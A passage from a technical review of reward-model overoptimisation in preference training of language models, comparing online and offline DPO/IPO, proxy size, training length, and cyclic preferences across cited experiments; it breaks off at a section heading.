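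The reasoning proxies agreed with the oracle more often than the verdict-only proxies at every size, but policies trained with the verdict-only proxies reached a higher peak oracle rating in seven of eight matched settings. Agreement was also an imperfect guide to policy quality among the reasoning proxies, since one with 79.2% agreement trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. These results count against a suggestion by Gao and colleagues, who had found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on test pairs are equally robust to optimisation.

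The result does not show that reasoning itself is harmful, because the two kinds of proxy also differed in training method. The oracle was a verdict-only model from the same family and may have favoured the verdict-only side. When Raychev and colleagues gave 80 pairs of outputs to another judge, the verdict-only side won 42, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

Proxy size had a clearer effect. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the peak rating rose from 1,488 with a verdict-only proxy of the same size to 1,719 with one of 14 billion. That 231-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 79% on the usual Elo scale. So if one of two training methods is tested with a larger proxy, readers could easily mistake the proxy's contribution for the method's.

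Larger policies declined sooner when the proxy reasoned first. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that policy size has little effect on where the peak occurs, because OpenAI located the peak by divergence rather than by steps. Raychev and colleagues did not try to connect the two findings, because their surviving records of divergence were smoothed and incomplete.

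A further way to delay the decline is to collect new labels on the policy's own responses, retrain the proxy and optimise again. Gao and colleagues estimated what this might achieve. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ with the same constants, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

The benefit of extra rounds grows only with $\log k$. A second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, but a fourth adds just $0.29\,\beta d$.

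Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 410-million-parameter policy, repeating most settings with eight random seeds. The gains shrank after the third round for most versions of the procedure, as the estimate would suggest. This was not a direct test of the formula, because the best version trained each new proxy on the labels from all rounds so far. The proxies therefore had more data each time, and there is no reason to expect $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to stay fixed. Even this version showed some overoptimisation after the fourth round.

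## Online and offline training compared on the same labels

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know how much fresh responses help without new oracle labels, so they used the same set of gold labels for their online and offline runs.

The researchers relabelled four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chat Arena, where users compare two chatbots side by side. The gold model for each task had 11 billion parameters and was trained on the original human judgments. The preference models' outputs depended slightly on which response came first, and online training easily exploited this, so the researchers queried the models in both orders. They recorded only which response came out ahead, so the gold labels contained no random noise.

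Each policy and each proxy had 770 million parameters. Offline runs trained the policy on the gold-labelled pairs with the IPO loss. Online runs first fitted a proxy to the same pairs. At each step, the policy then generated 32 new pairs of responses, the proxy labelled the winner of each pair, and the same IPO loss updated the policy. A run of 4,000 steps produced 128,000 new pairs this way and used no new gold labels.

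### The opponent and the budget

The gold model compared each policy's answers to the 2,048 test prompts with those of an opponent that Tang and colleagues call the "golden" policy. This opponent was trained in the same way as the online policies, except that its preference labels came from the gold model instead of the proxy, so its performance is an estimate of the best that the procedure can achieve. A score of 50% against it would mean that learning through a proxy had not reduced performance.

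Such a strong opponent compresses the lower end of the scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point gain in reward lifts a win rate of 50% to 73%, but a win rate of 5% only to 12.5%. The gap between two policies' scores also differs from their margin in a direct match. If one policy beats the golden policy 40% of the time and another 30%, the formula implies that the first would beat the second about 61% of the time. This conversion is only a rough guide, because a pairwise gold model need not follow Bradley–Terry. The prompts came from the training data, so the scores don't measure performance on new prompts.

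The researchers compared runs at equal KL divergence from the reference policy, estimating the divergence from 256 prompts. The online runs used more compute because they also required training a proxy and generating responses.

Tuning also mostly favoured offline training. For offline training, Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate (three values), the regularisation weight $\beta$ (three values) and the length of training (4,000 or 20,000 steps), and pooled the checkpoints from all runs. Online training had one setting, with $\beta=0.1$ and 4,000 steps. The best of many noisy checkpoints tends to look better than it is, and the longest offline runs made five times as many updates as online training. However, the online setting came partly from earlier work with extensive tuning on the summarisation task, so online training was at a disadvantage only on the other three datasets.

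(The $\beta$ here is the $\tau$ of the IPO formula given earlier, so 0.1 sets a target margin of 5. The paper's main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but only the version in its appendix, which works out to $1/(2\beta)$, fits the statement that a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference.)

Online training still generally had a higher win rate than offline training at a given divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap between the peaks was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on Chat Arena and harmlessness. Both kinds of training showed overoptimisation. The paper presents these results as plots and calls the overall gap statistically significant without naming a test.

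### Coverage and the order of the data

An online run learns from the responses of many successive policies, so it might win only because its data cover more of the possible responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run produced, together with the proxy's labels. An offline run that starts from the same weights and reads these pairs in the same batches and order makes the same updates as the online run. In practice, their training losses stayed within about 0.1% of each other for most of training, although losing even one or two batches made the losses diverge sharply.

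The researchers then shuffled the saved pairs at random and trained on them offline, again with several learning rates and values of $\beta$. The prompts, responses and labels were the same as in the online run, but in a different order. Overall, these policies did little better than those trained on the original pairs. On Chat Arena, however, the shuffled data brought offline training close to the online result, so the range of responses may account for most of the gap on that dataset.

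Light shuffling didn't lower the win rate at a given divergence, but heavier shuffling did. The responses can therefore come from a recent policy instead of the current one.

This test counts against the idea that IPO only needs the right responses to be somewhere in the dataset. Coverage may still matter. In the original order, each batch covers the responses that the policy is likely to give at that moment, and shuffling removes this match but keeps the overall coverage. Shuffled data also can't replace online training in practice, because an online run has to produce them first.

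### Better responses or closer ones

Offline training might also do worse because its data came from mediocre policies. To test this, Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs from the final online policies, which had high win rates, and labelled them with the gold model. They kept the same prompts, loss and starting policy, tuned the learning rate and trained for 20,000 steps. The resulting policies improved only slightly on the reference policy.

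The researchers see a conflict here with the theory of IPO, which they read as promising an improvement on whatever policy $\mu$ wrote the data. They suspect that the theory fails because it assumes that $\mu$ gives every possible response some probability, whereas a real policy covers only a small part of them. But the theory promises less than they suggest. The ideal IPO policy $\pi^*$ maximises $W(\pi,\mu)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Since $\mu$ is itself a candidate and has a win rate of ½ against itself, all that follows is

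$$W(\pi^*,\mu)\;\ge\;\tfrac12-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the right-hand side is zero once $\mu$ is 5 nats from the reference policy, so a trained policy could fall far below $\mu$ without violating this guarantee.

Two further datasets helped to separate quality from closeness to the reference policy. The gold model labelled all the pairs.

| Source of the two responses | Close to the reference policy | Contrast between them | Offline training |
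|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | Small | Better |
| Reference policy and online policy at step 800 | One | Large | Better |
| Online policy at step 800 and at step 4,000 | Neither | Large | Worse |
| Online policy at step 4,000, sampled twice | Neither | Small | Worse |

The original responses count as close because the researchers had fine-tuned the reference policy to imitate both the winners and the losers. Which of the two better datasets performed better depended on the task. A large contrast between the responses did not help when both were far from the starting policy. Tang and colleagues interpret this to mean that data resembling the policy's own responses allow a sound first step, like the opening stage of an online run.

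### Classifying pairs well and writing worse

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can serve as a classifier. A pair counts as correct if its margin is positive, which means training has moved the policy towards the winner relative to the loser. Tang and colleagues found that offline policies reached an accuracy of 60–70% on the labelled pairs, while proxies of the same size reached 70–90%. Perhaps online training does better because proxies classify pairs more accurately than policies do.

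To examine this, they plotted accuracy against win rate over the course of single runs with the default settings. The two had little correlation among offline checkpoints. Online policies stayed just below 50% accuracy on the same pairs but wrote better responses. Raising a policy's accuracy on a fixed dataset is therefore unlikely to improve its writing much. But this evidence concerns the policy's accuracy, not the proxy's. Online runs with deliberately weakened proxies would be needed to measure how much online training benefits from the proxy's greater accuracy.

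A policy can rank a pair of responses correctly without writing good responses. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 1%, and training lowers the winner to 0.1% and the loser to 0.001%. The policy ranks the pair correctly, and the loss is small because the margin is log 100, or 4.6, close to the IPO target of 5. But the policy now writes something else 99.9% of the time, and this pair's loss does not determine whether the lost probability has gone to good responses or bad ones.

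Something similar happened in the experiments, where the winning responses in the dataset became less likely in every run, most steeply in the offline ones. Online training can correct a shift of probability towards bad responses because its pairs are sampled from the current policy. The bad responses soon appear in the samples, and the proxy can mark them down. The constant change of pairs also explains online training's low accuracy.

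Even the online policies could not classify pairs of their own responses better than chance. The ideal IPO policy would classify every pair correctly under a Bradley–Terry oracle, so all the trained policies were far from ideal.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure called ranking accuracy. It counts a pair as correct only if the policy gives the winner at least as high a probability as the loser, with no adjustment for the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy makes the loser 100 times as likely as the winner, and training reduces this to twice as likely. The margin has risen from zero to log 50, so the pair counts as correct under Tang and colleagues' measure but not under ranking accuracy.

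Most of the preference-tuned models that Chen and colleagues tested had a ranking accuracy below 60%. Zephyr 7B, an open model trained with DPO, scored 42% on one set of validation pairs, or 54% after an adjustment for length. In theory it should have done far better. If a fraction $\alpha$ of raters prefer the winner, perfect optimisation of the RLHF or DPO objective gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

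With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, the last factor is $4^{10}$, or about a million, which would reverse almost any wrong ranking. Actual DPO training rarely reversed wrong rankings. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which can fall a lot while a ranking stays wrong. In the example with the factor of 100, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52 at $\beta=0.1$.

They also found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while the policy is near the reference policy, but move in opposite directions once it is far away. The correlation over a whole run could therefore be near zero even if the two are closely related at each stage. This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found so little correlation, although they measured accuracy differently.

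### Other losses and larger policies

IPO is a contrastive loss, meaning it depends on the difference between the winner and the loser. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a non-contrastive loss they call best-of-2, which ignores the loser and fine-tunes the policy on the winner of each pair. Online training kept its lead on two of the three datasets they discuss. On the third, Chat Arena, online and offline training were about equal, with offline slightly ahead at high divergence.

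The shuffled data, however, now did about as well as online training, at least over the range of divergence these runs reached. So for best-of-2, coverage does explain most of the gap. A plausible reason is that the best-of-2 loss can fall only if the responses in the data become more likely, whereas IPO can reach its target margin while both responses become less likely.

The choice among contrastive losses seems to matter much less. In a slightly earlier experiment, *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them offline on the summarisation task, again with an 11-billion-parameter gold model as judge and a golden policy as opponent. Each loss applies a different function $f$ to $\beta h$, where $h$ is the margin. Three of the losses were those of DPO, IPO and SLiC (whose loss is zero once the margin is large enough), and the other three came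 from the literature on classification. The researchers trained with a range of $\beta$ values and two learning rates, and scored a checkpoint every 2,000 steps up to 20,000.

All six losses produced similar curves of win rate against divergence, with similar peak win rates. The best value of $\beta$ was about 1 for IPO's squared loss and a truncated version of it, but nearer 10 for most of the others. An experiment that used the same $\beta$ for every loss would therefore mainly compare how tightly each one held the policy to the reference.

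An expansion around the starting point explains part of this difference. For a small margin,

$$f(\beta h)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta h+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2h^2.$$

Since $f'(0)$ is negative, the second term rewards a larger margin, and the third penalises any movement away from the reference policy. The penalty's relative strength is $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for DPO's logistic loss. Early in training, DPO with $\beta=2$ therefore behaves like the squared loss with $\beta=1$. The rest of the difference must come from larger margins, where the squared loss pushes the policy back and the logistic loss does not.

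The same analysis suggests one reason why online training performs better at a given divergence. *Generalized Preference Optimization* proves that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of $\tfrac12h^2$, averaged over pairs sampled from the current policy. Online IPO applies its penalty to such pairs, whereas offline IPO applies it only to the responses in its dataset, so the policy can drift on all the others. In the offline summarisation runs, the penalty and the divergence moved together while the policy was near the reference, but less closely as the policy moved away.

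Finally, Tang and colleagues tested whether larger policies would close the gap. They trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters and kept the proxy and the golden policy the same. Larger policies reached higher peaks at roughly the same divergence as before. The gap between online training and offline training on the original pairs narrowed only slowly, while the gap between online training and training on shuffled data narrowed considerably on two of three tasks. To save compute, they trained the larger policies with smaller batches and fewer steps, so these trends are a weak basis for predicting results at larger sizes.

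### Later explanations of the online advantage

Tang and colleagues concluded that the key factor is sampling from the current policy, but it is unclear why this would help. A proxy fitted to a set of labels contains no information about the oracle that the labels lack, so using it to judge new responses cannot add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training produce the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the proxy and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and that training finds the exact optimum.

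They then looked for the condition that fails in practice. They fine-tuned models from Pythia, an open family of language models, to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO for both online and offline training. For the online runs, they sampled 25 responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same labels, and paired the best with the worst. With the same starting model, settings and number of gradient steps, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline training, as judged by GPT-4o. The labels came from people, so this was not strictly an oracle experiment, but it supports the 2024 result with a different loss and equal numbers of gradient steps.

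In one variant, GPT-4o was a true oracle because it both labelled the pairs and judged the results. All the pairs came from the starting model. A round of online training from that model did only about as well as offline DPO, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline data work best when they are close to the starting policy. But a round of online training from the offline DPO policy still improved that policy, without any new labels.

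Swamy and colleagues argue that online training does better because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from a limited number of labels, so online training has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while offline training has to search among all policies. In support, they found that separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained as classifiers on the same labels, as Tang and colleagues had found with their proxies.

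Their explanation predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. They first tested this with two-word summaries, where online training gained only about one percentage point. The second test used ROUGE-L as the oracle, which scores how closely a summary matches the wording of one written by a person. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training gained nothing in this test, even though there was still room to improve, since an extra epoch of offline training helped slightly. The two-word result is less decisive because a fixed dataset can also cover short responses more easily.

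Swamy and colleagues doubt that weaker regularisation explains why offline training does worse, partly because both of their methods used the same penalty. That argument is incomplete, since the same penalty restrains different responses when the data differ.

Another explanation relies on coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO in rounds, with new responses from the current policy and new oracle labels in each round. It represents responses by numerical features and defines coverage as the smallest number $C$ such that, in every direction of this feature space, the target policy's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampling policy's. When $C$ is high, the samples provide little information about the differences that matter. The first round moves the policy closer to the target, which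 lowers $C$ and makes the next round of labels more informative.

For a simplified class of policies and a Bradley–Terry oracle, they prove that offline training from the starting policy's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to come within an error of $\varepsilon$. Online training needs about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $R$ bounds the initial distance to the target. With $C=1{,}000$, $R=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is 100,000 labels offline and about 3,400 online.

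Kim and colleagues also compared online and offline DPO on Reddit summaries, averaging the results over five runs. Online DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off after its first pass over the first round's data and then declined. But a reward model labelled new pairs in every round, so the online runs used about five times as many distinct labels. The test cannot separate the effect of fresh responses from that of extra oracle queries.

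This theory refines the 2024 finding on coverage. Tang and colleagues tested the coverage of a whole dataset, whereas Kim and colleagues study the coverage of the current policy, which changes during training. The theory also relies on new information from the oracle, but Tang and colleagues' online runs never received any. If a proxy provides the labels, the theory implies that the policy will quickly converge to the proxy's preferences, including its mistakes.

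Neither later explanation accounts for the shuffled-data result. In Kim and colleagues' model, each round finds the policy that exactly minimises the loss on its batch, so the order of the examples cannot matter, and the pooled data from all rounds would still include the informative later batches. Shuffled data should also work under Swamy and colleagues' argument, since the proxy has already applied its simple rule to every pair. Yet with IPO, shuffled data worked well only on Chat Arena. Both theories assume exact optimisation, and the result may instead depend on how gradient training on a contrastive loss behaves when the policy rarely gives the responses in its data. The shuffled-data gap narrows in larger policies, which fits this idea if larger networks come closer to the exact optimum.

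## How long to train direct methods, and on what data

Direct methods such as DPO and IPO can overoptimise even though they have no separate proxy model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that performance can start to decline before a policy has seen every training pair once.

### Peaks within a single epoch

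The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries labelled by people. They trained for one epoch with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, each at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

For all three losses, the win rate rose with divergence from the reference policy and then fell. In runs with weak regularisation, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the epoch, then fell while divergence kept growing. With 128 pairs per update, an epoch was about 720 updates, so the peak came near update 180. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150 updates, so these runs were getting worse for nearly all of their time at the full learning rate.

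The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, and the largest was the most resistant. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that policy size hardly affects where the peak occurs, because OpenAI kept the proxy reward model separate from the policy. A policy trained with DPO also serves as its own reward model, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the proxy, and larger proxies did better in OpenAI's experiments too.

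IPO reached lower divergences than the other losses at the same $\beta$ and declined less. Some of that advantage may come from the scale of $\beta$, since Tang and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ for IPO's squared loss was about a tenth of that for most other losses.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted OpenAI's reinforcement-learning formula, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, to the win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of OpenAI's best-of-*n* formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the data do not show which of the two formulas direct methods follow.

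The main weakness of this experiment as an oracle comparison is that its win rates measure agreement with GPT-4 rather than with the people who labelled the training pairs. A policy could get worse by GPT-4's standards while improving by the labellers'. This mismatch is unlikely to fully explain the decline in win rate, because Tang and colleagues saw offline IPO decline when one gold model both labelled the pairs and judged the outputs. The evaluation also used only 256 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 3 points, so the general shape of the curves is more reliable than the exact location of any one peak.

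*Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. DPO's win rate against the reference policy peaked and then declined, even as the policy classified held-out pairs more and more accurately. The win rate of a reinforcement-learning run with a learned reward model did not decline over the range tested. But DPO had the higher win rate at low divergence, so a comparison limited to that range would have favoured it.

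Two later papers help explain why weakly regularised runs decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used a toy problem with four responses to compare the gradient of the penalty implicit in offline DPO and IPO with the gradient of the true KL divergence. The two gradients pointed in similar directions when $\beta$ was large, but their directions quickly diverged as $\beta$ shrank and could even become opposite.

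*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss stays the same if the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Each response then contributes $\pi\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the penalty, and this term is smallest when $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}/e$. A policy that is optimal under this narrower penalty moves probability to responses that nobody compared, leaving every response in the dataset with at most 37% of its original probability, as long as some response outside the dataset has an estimated reward at least as high.

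### One epoch against two

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) had to allow for unequal numbers of updates per epoch when they tested their method, DPO-PoP, against DPO. DPO-PoP trains on comparisons that label which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the loss pushes the policy's margin on the first pair above its current margin on the second. They formed 120,000 such comparisons from about 60,000 preference pairs, so one epoch of DPO-PoP had twice as many optimiser steps as one epoch of DPO.

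They also trained the baselines for two epochs to check whether the extra steps explained the method's success. The policies had 3 billion parameters, and the oracle was UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on the same public dataset, UltraFeedback. The opponent was a policy trained with plain DPO.

| Method | Win rate, one epoch | Win rate, two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a fixed margin of 1 | 54.9% | 57.6% |
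| DPO with margins from the dataset's scores | 61.3% | 56.1% |
| DPO with pairs weighted by those scores | 53.7% | 59.5% |
| DPO-PoP, pairs of preferences chosen at random | 62.4% | – |

The second epoch reversed the order of the three baselines, so the best method in a comparison of only these three would depend on whether they were trained for one epoch or two. By contrast, repeating data had made little difference to OpenAI's proxy reward models.

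None of the baselines reached 62.4%, and Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the new objective. For the full dataset, this is plausible but not firmly established. DPO-PoP leads the best one-epoch baseline by 1.1 points, and each of the two win rates has a confidence interval of about ±1.1 points. DPO-PoP also came first under a different reward model, Skywork, by 1.5 points in a single run. Chittepu and colleagues do not specify whether the opponent in the two-epoch comparisons had trained for one epoch or two. If it was two, the one-epoch and two-epoch results have different opponents, and 59.5% cannot be compared directly with 62.4%.

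In the two-epoch check, the baselines took 7,580 optimiser steps and DPO-PoP took 7,595, but DPO-PoP used more computation because it also has to evaluate the weaker preference in each comparison. This raised the training time from 16.7 to 20.7 hours. The researchers argue that extra computation could help a baseline only through more optimisation, which they had already equalised. DPO-PoP also received 120,000 labels for the relative strength of preferences, which plain DPO did not have.

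A further experiment shows why the check matters. With only 7,500 preferences, DPO-PoP had a win rate of 77% against plain DPO, 17 points more than the best baseline. But it used four or eight times as many comparisons as preferences, and so four or eight times as many updates as one epoch of DPO. When the number of comparisons equalled the number of preferences, it scored 57%, while the baseline that used the dataset's scores reached 60%. The researchers did not report longer baseline runs for this small dataset, so much of the 17-point lead may come from longer training.

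### How rare responses distort DPO

More training cannot make up for missing comparisons. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a three-armed bandit, which has one prompt and three possible responses. The average rewards are 1, 1.5 and 1, so response 2 is best. Both responses in each training pair come from a data distribution that gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03.

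Most of the resulting pairs contain response 2 twice and carry no information. A pair compares responses 1 and 2 with probability 2 × 0.04 × 0.93, or 7.4%, and responses 2 and 3 with probability 5.6%. A dataset of 90 pairs would contain about 78 useless pairs, seven comparisons of responses 1 and 2, and five of responses 2 and 3.

At the average rewards, response 2 beats each of the others 62% of the time. The simulation also adds random noise to the rewards, which brings this nearer to 59%. But response 1 still wins most of its seven comparisons with response 2 25% of the time, and response 3 wins most of its five 28% of the time. In nearly half of such datasets, at least one worse response looks better than response 2.

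DPO then magnifies the error. Suppose that response 3 wins three of its five comparisons and response 1 wins three of its seven. The observed odds against response 2 are 1.5 for response 3 and 0.75 for response 1, and DPO's optimum multiplies each reference probability by these odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If the reference policy equals the data distribution and $\beta=0.1$, the three weights are

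$$0.04\times0.75^{10}\approx0.002,\qquad 0.93,\qquad 0.03\times1.5^{10}\approx1.73.$$

Dividing by their sum gives response 3 a probability of 65%. If one of its three wins had been a loss, that probability would have been below 0.1%.

One remedy is to penalise moves towards responses that are rare in the data. The χ²PO method does this with a penalty based on $\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. When the reference policy is the data distribution, this sum is 1/0.93, or 1.08, for a policy that always gives response 2, and 1/0.03, or 33, for one that always gives response 3. Moving to response 3 is therefore penalised much more heavily. In the simulation, χ²PO did better than DPO.

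The remedy fails when the data distribution is unknown and the reference policy is a poor approximation of it. The second version of the problem has the same data, but the reference policy gives response 3 a probability of 99.95% and each of the others 0.025%. The sum is now 4,000 for a policy that always gives response 2, but only 1 for a policy that always gives response 3. χ²PO therefore treats the best-tested response as the riskiest and chooses an inferior one.

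DPO fails in this version too, again because the outcome depends on a handful of comparisons. The reference policy strongly prefers response 3, but Barla and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes that preference equivalent to only 0.008 points of reward. With $\beta=0.1$ it would be equivalent to 0.83 points, more than response 2's true lead of 0.5, and the policy would give response 3 about 96% of the time even with unlimited labels.

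The paper's own method, PEPO, does not need to know the data distribution. It splits the pairs into several parts, trains a policy on each, and gives each response the lowest score any of these policies assigns it. If response 3 wins both of its comparisons in one part and only one of three in another, its lowest score puts it behind response 2. This rule lowers the scores of rare responses most, because their estimates vary most between parts. PEPO found the best response in both versions, given enough data.

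The researchers also trained language models on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many other models, so the data distribution really is unknown. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had not produced the labels. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off if the data were split into enough parts. DPO peaked much later here than in the Pythia runs, but these runs trained only small add-on weights and used a different learning rate and dataset. The best number of epochs in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the best number in another.

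### When training has no end point

So far, a longer run has meant more updates on the same pairs. Many developers instead train in rounds, collecting new preferences on the latest policy's responses and sometimes making that policy the new reference. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse what happens to IPO over many such rounds if each round finds the exact optimum. The update is

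$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha}\exp(P\mu_t/\tau),\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\pi_0.$$

Here $P\mu_t$ lists each response's win rate against the policy $\mu_t$ that supplies the comparisons. The share of comparisons from the current policy is $\lambda$, with the rest from a fixed policy $\pi_0$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference follows the current policy, and $\tau$ is IPO's regularisation weight. (The paper uses $\beta$ for $1/\tau$, so a larger $\beta$ there means a weaker tie to the reference.)

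The simplest cyclic oracle is rock-paper-scissors, in which each response beats one rival with probability $\tfrac12+a$ and loses to the other with the same probability. For $a=0.4$ the table is:

| | Against response 1 | Against response 2 | Against response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Response 2 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Response 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_0$ are uniform, the uniform policy is a fixed point of the update. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy starting near it will keep oscillating if

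$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}>1.$$

Each round rotates a small deviation from the uniform policy and multiplies its size by the square root of the left-hand side. They also prove that training converges from any starting point if

$$\alpha+\frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2<1,$$

where the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and equals $\sqrt3\,a$ here. With a fixed reference ($\alpha=0$) and comparisons only from the current policy ($\lambda=1$), the table above guarantees convergence for $\tau$ above 0.35 and oscillation for $\tau$ below 0.23. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference ($\alpha=1$), the uniform policy is unstable for every $\tau$, provided that $\lambda$ is above zero.

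The effect on win rates can be large. Take $\alpha=0$, $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, and start from a policy that always gives response 1. The formula then produces these results:

| Round | Most likely response | Win rate against previous round | Win rate against starting policy | Win rate against uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Response 3 (98%) | 89% | 89% | 50% |
| 2 | Response 2 (98%) | 88% | 12% | 50% |
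| 3 | Response 1 (98%) | 87% | 49% | 50% |

Every round looks like a great success against the one before, yet after three rounds the policy is back almost where it began.

A different failure, collapse onto a single response, occurs when preferences are strongly transitive: the responses have a clear order, and a preference for the first of three over the third is at least as strong as either preference between neighbours. Bradley–Terry oracles meet this condition. The policy ends up giving only the top response when $\alpha=1$, and when $\alpha$ is below 1 it comes arbitrarily close to doing so as $\lambda/(\tau(1-\alpha))$ grows. The win rate under such an oracle does not reveal the collapse, because the remaining response is the one the oracle ranks highest.

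How often real preferences cycle is less clear. The researchers built tables of four responses each from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes, and kept 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Oscillations in the cyclic tables grew on average with $\alpha$ and with $\lambda/\tau$. But the researchers chose an attribute at random for each pair, so some cycles may exist only because one pair was judged on, for example, correctness and the next on verbosity. They also ran the update directly on the tables and trained no language models.

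### Comparing whole curves

It is sensible to compare methods over the whole of training instead of at one agreed end point. In the Pythia experiments, this would change which settings look best. A researcher who scored each run only at the end of the epoch would tend to choose a large $\beta$, because the runs with a small $\beta$ had already passed their peaks.

Applying the rule to DPO-PoP requires more than the one- and two-epoch results. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which normally falls close to zero by the end of a run. Halfway through a two-epoch run, the learning rate is still at half its maximum, so a one-epoch run is not equivalent to the first half of a two-epoch run. A fair test would score every method, including DPO-PoP, at several points in runs of each length.

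In the three-response problem, a curve would reveal DPO's mistake only if the reference policy was already good. A reference policy that matches the data gives response 2 in 93% of cases, so a run that goes wrong gets visibly worse and stopping early helps. If the reference policy nearly always gives response 3, a run that wrongly favours response 3 starts badly and stays there, so its curve is flat, with no peak to suggest that anything is wrong. Repeating the run on new samples of preference pairs would expose the problem.

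Comparisons under cyclic preferences need several opponents as well as several stopping points. In the example above, the win rate against the starting policy swings between 12% and 89%, while the win rate against the uniform policy stays constant. Choosing the highest win rate against the starting policy would credit the method for a lucky stopping time. Averaging the policies from the three rounds gives almost exactly the uniform policy, which is the Nash equilibrium here.

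Reporting the highest point on a win-rate curve tends to overstate a method's performance if the same prompts are used to choose the checkpoint and to score it. Barla and colleagues compared PEPO with its rivals at each method's best epoch, as measured on the test prompts. If four checkpoints were equally good and had independent errors of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 1.5 points better than it was. Validation loss is not a reliable way to choose instead, because in their DPO runs the checkpoint with the lowest loss did not have the highest win rate. It is safer to choose the checkpoint by oracle win rate on one set of prompts and report its win rate on another.

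## Six game-based methods trained for ten epochs each

When the leading responses form a preference cycle, each loses to another, so a method that looks for the single best response has no stable target. Several recent methods aim for a Nash equilibrium policy instead. Zhou and colleagues proposed one, extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), and compared it with five others by training each for ten epochs under the same preference oracle. EGPO had the highest win rate against the reference policy after every epoch, but the order of the other methods changed during training.

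### Preferences as a two-player game

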